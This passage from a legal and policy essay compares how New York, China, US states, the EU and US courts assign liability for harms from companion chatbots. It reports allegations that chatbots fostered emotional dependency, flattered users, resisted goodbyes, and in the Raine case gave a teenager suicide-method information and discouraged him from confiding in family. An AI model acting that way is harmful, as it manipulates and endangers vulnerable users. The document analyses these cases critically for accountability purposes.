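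*NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* (Atkins, 2026) reports that business groups have called New York's law unconstitutionally vague and too broad. In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum similarly asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The objection to breadth is stronger than the objection that perfect control is impossible. A state can reasonably decide that a company should not offer its product to children if it cannot stop the product from trying to win their affection. But the law might also apply to a homework assistant that tells a pupil it likes her essay.

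The law gives operators little reason to stay ignorant of how their chatbots behave or how old their users are. It does not require proof that an operator knew how its chatbot behaved. Operators must also use an approved method of checking age before they give anyone these features, and a user's own claim to be an adult is not enough. A firm that offers the features without checking ages would break the law even if all its users were adults. Without this requirement, companies would have a reason not to ask about age, because the law's definition of a "covered minor" requires actual knowledge of the user's age.

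The reference to chatbots' "non-sentient nature" may also conflict with how OpenAI and Anthropic prefer their models to answer questions about machine experience. Both companies prefer their models to treat the question as open, but giving a child that answer might now count as deceptive in New York.

### Duties to take precautions

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, combine bans on outputs with duties to take precautions. According to Latham & Watkins' guide *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they forbid providers to generate content that encourages suicide, cater excessively to users or induce emotional dependency. Taken literally, these bans are as strict as New York's, but the firm interprets them in practice as a duty to take measures such as checking training data and filtering replies.

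Many of the other duties concern things a provider controls directly. It may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. It must display reminders that the content is AI-generated if a user shows signs of dependence, and a notice for every two consecutive hours of use. It must also provide an easy way to leave, and may not keep the conversation going when a user asks to leave. The companions that De Freitas and colleagues tested, which often answered a goodbye with a reason to stay, could break this last rule. A provider can easily add an exit button, but its software will sometimes fail to recognise a goodbye in ordinary conversation.

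Providers must also assess their service before launch, after major technical changes, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The later assessments are valuable because evidence about attachment accumulates only as people use the product. Provincial authorities review the reports, which must cover how long people use the service and how it handles emergencies, so a provider cannot easily avoid collecting this information. However, where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. The authorities' power to suspend a service probably matters more to a large company than the fine.

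By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all twelve require companies to disclose that users are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Most also require "reasonable measures" to protect minors from harms such as sexual content and emotional manipulation. New York's 2025 law, which remains in force alongside the state's new one, requires a reminder every three hours that the user is not talking to a human (WSHU, *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots*, 2025).

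Companies can do all of this, but it may not achieve what lawmakers want. For example, many distressed users mistook Little Window for a human despite Chayn's notices. A duty to take reasonable measures is more flexible because it can become stricter as better methods appear, but someone has to decide what is reasonable. California has gone further with a law signed in September 2026. According to Boston 25 News, chatbot developers there must work out how their products could harm children, give evidence of their efforts to remove those dangers, and have an independent auditor check them. A developer can meet these requirements without full control of its model, and an auditor may notice if the tests were poor.

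Connecticut's standard is harsher. According to Tobey and colleagues, a company may not offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A large language model is capable of almost any conversation with the right prompt, so a strict court could find a violation before the chatbot had harmed anyone. But a company gains nothing by refusing to test its chatbot, because the law covers what the company should have expected as well as what it knew.

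### Defective products in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects, whether or not they were careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. According to the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. This comes close to answering Matthias directly, because unpredictability by itself does not excuse the manufacturer.

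The directive also treats a product as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer modifies or updates it, authorises someone else to do so, or can supply updates. The manufacturer need not be able to predict the product's behaviour. Nora would therefore remain within her firm's control as long as the firm ran the service, even if nobody there could explain her replies. The 1985 directive let a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first put the product into circulation. The new directive removes that defence for defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. If Nora's supplier replaced the model with the firm's consent and the new version injured someone, the firm could be liable as manufacturer and the supplier as the maker of a defective component.

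A manufacturer still has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was within its control. The standard is the knowledge available in the world, not what the company knew, so a firm cannot use its own failure to test as an excuse. But the defence could help a developer that is the first to encounter a wholly new side effect. Nora's firm would also have to keep up with research after launch, because new knowledge counts for as long as the firm controls her.

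The directive's rules on evidence also reduce, but do not eliminate, the legal advantage a company gains by not testing its system. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. A company that never tested has no results to disclose, but the court can still presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

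The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, along with some damage to property and data. It does not cover ordinary distress, or the breach of privacy that a man's sister suffers when he tells Nora about her illness. It also leaves open whether a dangerous reply can make a chatbot a defective product. Its introductory text says that information is not a product, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that bad health advice did not make a printed newspaper defective. A chatbot company could argue that a dangerous reply is also only information. A claimant would answer that the defective product is the software that produced the reply.

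The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write them into national law. Earlier products remain under the old rules, but a substantial modification through an update or continued learning can count as a new release. Claimants normally cannot sue a private company under a directive alone, so they have to rely on national law. Countries can also restrict the defence for undiscoverable defects, within limits, so the same reply could lead to liability in one country and not in another. Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence under the 1985 directive.

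### How the EU AI Act divides duties

The AI Act sets duties in advance and does not itself give an injured person compensation. It divides these duties among companies according to their roles, but its names for those roles can be misleading. Nora's firm rents the model, yet it is a provider under the Act because it puts an AI system on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as a care home that offers Nora to its residents.

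| Organisation | Role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of Nora's model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and summarise the training content; for models with systemic risk, also evaluate the model, reduce those risks and report serious incidents |
| Company that substantially retrains the model | Provider of the modified model | The same duties, limited to the modification |
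| Nora's firm | Provider of an AI system | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, avoid prohibited manipulation, and meet many further duties if the system is high-risk |
| Care home | Deployer | Avoid prohibited manipulation; if the system is high-risk, follow the instructions, monitor it and assign human oversight |

An AI companion sold for entertainment is usually not high-risk, so the longest list of duties does not apply. Deployers and others can become providers of a high-risk system, for example by changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Some deployers of high-risk systems must also carry out the Article 27 assessment.

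This division mostly follows what each organisation can do. The supplier can evaluate the model, which the care home cannot do, but only the care home can see that a resident has stopped coming to meals. The division works less well for companies that modify models. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating a modifier as a model provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Cheng and colleagues' DumT training and the experiments on insecure code showed that behaviour can change with far less. A firm that fine-tunes Nora's model would normally fall far below the threshold, even though it might be the only company able to test for the side effects.

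The Act's ban on manipulation deals more directly with behaviour that nobody planned. It covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that have the "objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. According to the Act's introductory text, a company need not have intended the harm, though there is some allowance for outside factors that the company could not reasonably foresee or mitigate. Nora's firm probably could not rely on that allowance for a pattern that appears in its own logs every week. A supplier whose model falls below the threshold for systemic risk has fewer reasons to look for such patterns, because its main duties are to document the model and inform others.

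### Design-defect claims in the United States

American families have mostly sued under general product liability law, which varies by state. In many states, plaintiffs alleging a design defect have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The alternative has to be workable, and its cost and any loss of usefulness count against it. California also allows plaintiffs to argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. If they argue from risks and benefits instead, they have to show that the design caused the injury, and the company then has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

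This suits a developer with only partial control better than a ban on outputs does, because liability depends on whether another design would have been safer, not on whether the developer could have prevented every bad reply. An alternative design for Nora might add an instruction to accept goodbyes or a collection of staff-written answers for users in crisis. Both are cheap and already exist in some form elsewhere.

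Causation is harder to establish, because a safer chatbot only makes harm less likely. Suppose that one design leads to serious injury for 4 in every 10,000 users in crisis and an alternative leads to serious injury for 1 in every 10,000. If the alternative harms nobody whom the original would have spared, the chance that it would have prevented a particular injury is

(4 − 1) / 4 = 75%

Civil courts usually decide on what is more likely than not, so these figures would support the injured user's claim. If the alternative reduced the number of injuries only from 4 to 3, the chance that it would have prevented a particular user's injury would be 25%. On statistics alone, every injured user would then lose, even though the company could have prevented a quarter of the injuries. Chat records may give stronger evidence about what happened in a particular case.

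Companies also dispute whether product law applies. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court filings as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product. Other possible defences are the First Amendment, which protects speech, and Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for content posted by others. Section 230 fits chatbots poorly because the developer supplies the model that writes the reply.

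Plaintiffs try to avoid both defences by suing over design instead of content. This approach has succeeded so far in a California case about social media addiction, where a judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube in June 2026. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content on it (Mondaq, *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*). Meta expects to win on appeal. Design is harder to separate from content in a chatbot. A judge can consider endless scrolling apart from the videos, but a chatbot's sycophancy exists only in what it writes. A plaintiff can still point to the reward or instruction that made sycophancy more likely, if it appears in the company's records.

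#### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. She alleged that he had become dependent on its chatbots and that their design had contributed to his death. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed her claims about defective design and inadequate warnings to proceed. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbots' output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

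Lawyers describe the ruling differently. The National Law Review article reports that the court found the chatbot to be a product because the claims concerned specific design features, whereas Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the question remained open. The accounts differ largely because the judge was deciding only whether the case could continue if the allegations were true. At that stage, she treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from its design and not from the ideas expressed in it. Character.AI and Google settled lawsuits including Garcia's in January 2026, according to The Indian Express, which cites Reuters, so no court decided whether the design was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death.

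#### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died by suicide on 11 April 2025, at age 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods, and discouraged him from telling his family. They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", including GPT-4o's memory, human-like mannerisms and heightened sycophancy.

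The complaint also describes a possible alternative design that OpenAI had once used. The Raines allege that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, and that on 8 May 2024 OpenAI replaced this rule with an instruction to let users feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". They allege that OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025. By their account, Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

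If OpenAI did use the earlier rule, it will find it hard to argue that no alternative was workable. It could still argue that a flat refusal would have left other users in distress without help. The timing of the later change is weaker evidence. Publishing a rule does not by itself change a model, so the Raines would need to show that the new wording changed the model Adam used, and that the change mattered.

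OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In its November 2025 answer to the family's complaint, it said the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people, as MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports. It also said he had shown serious risk factors for years before using ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI argued that misuse and "unforeseeable use" contributed to the harm, and that he broke terms forbidding users to seek advice on self-harm, according to TechSpot. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

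Each side describes OpenAI's control in the way that helps its case. "Programmed to act" overstates what a developer can specify, but it is hard to believe that suicidal users were "unforeseeable". OpenAI published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning only after Adam's death, so the estimate does not prove what the company knew before then, but OpenAI could have looked earlier. The 100 referrals do not settle the matter either, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and give dangerous help in another. A company fully controls the wording of its terms of use, but a rule does little to protect a desperate teenager who has probably never read it. New York's new law voids contract terms meant to shift liability for violations of the law onto users.

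The case has not reached a finding on any of this. On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge joined it with other cases against OpenAI for coordinated proceedings. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases in total, while The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts 12. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen by July and that lawyers expected 50 or more. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). The Mondaq article, from early 2026, noted that the court had not resolved duty, defect or causation, and the later steps reported are procedural.

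#### What lawsuits encourage companies to record

Negligence in US law depends on what a reasonable company would have known, and in California a company has to warn of risks that were known or scientifically knowable. Ignorance is not openly rewarded under these rules, but companies may still have a reason to avoid considering safer designs, because their records can be used as evidence against them. A good impact assessment should record that Nora's firm rejected a safer design because it would reduce subscriptions. A plaintiff's lawyer could use that record to help prove that an alternative was workable and that the firm knowingly disregarded a danger, which can justify punitive damages. A firm that never considered the alternative has no such record. Lawmakers can weaken this incentive by requiring every company to keep these records and treating their absence as a violation.

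Claims about misleading customers work differently, because a company has direct control over its advertising even if it has only partial control over its model. A company that has not tested its chatbot with distressed teenagers can choose not to tell their parents that it is safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The states allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe although its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026).
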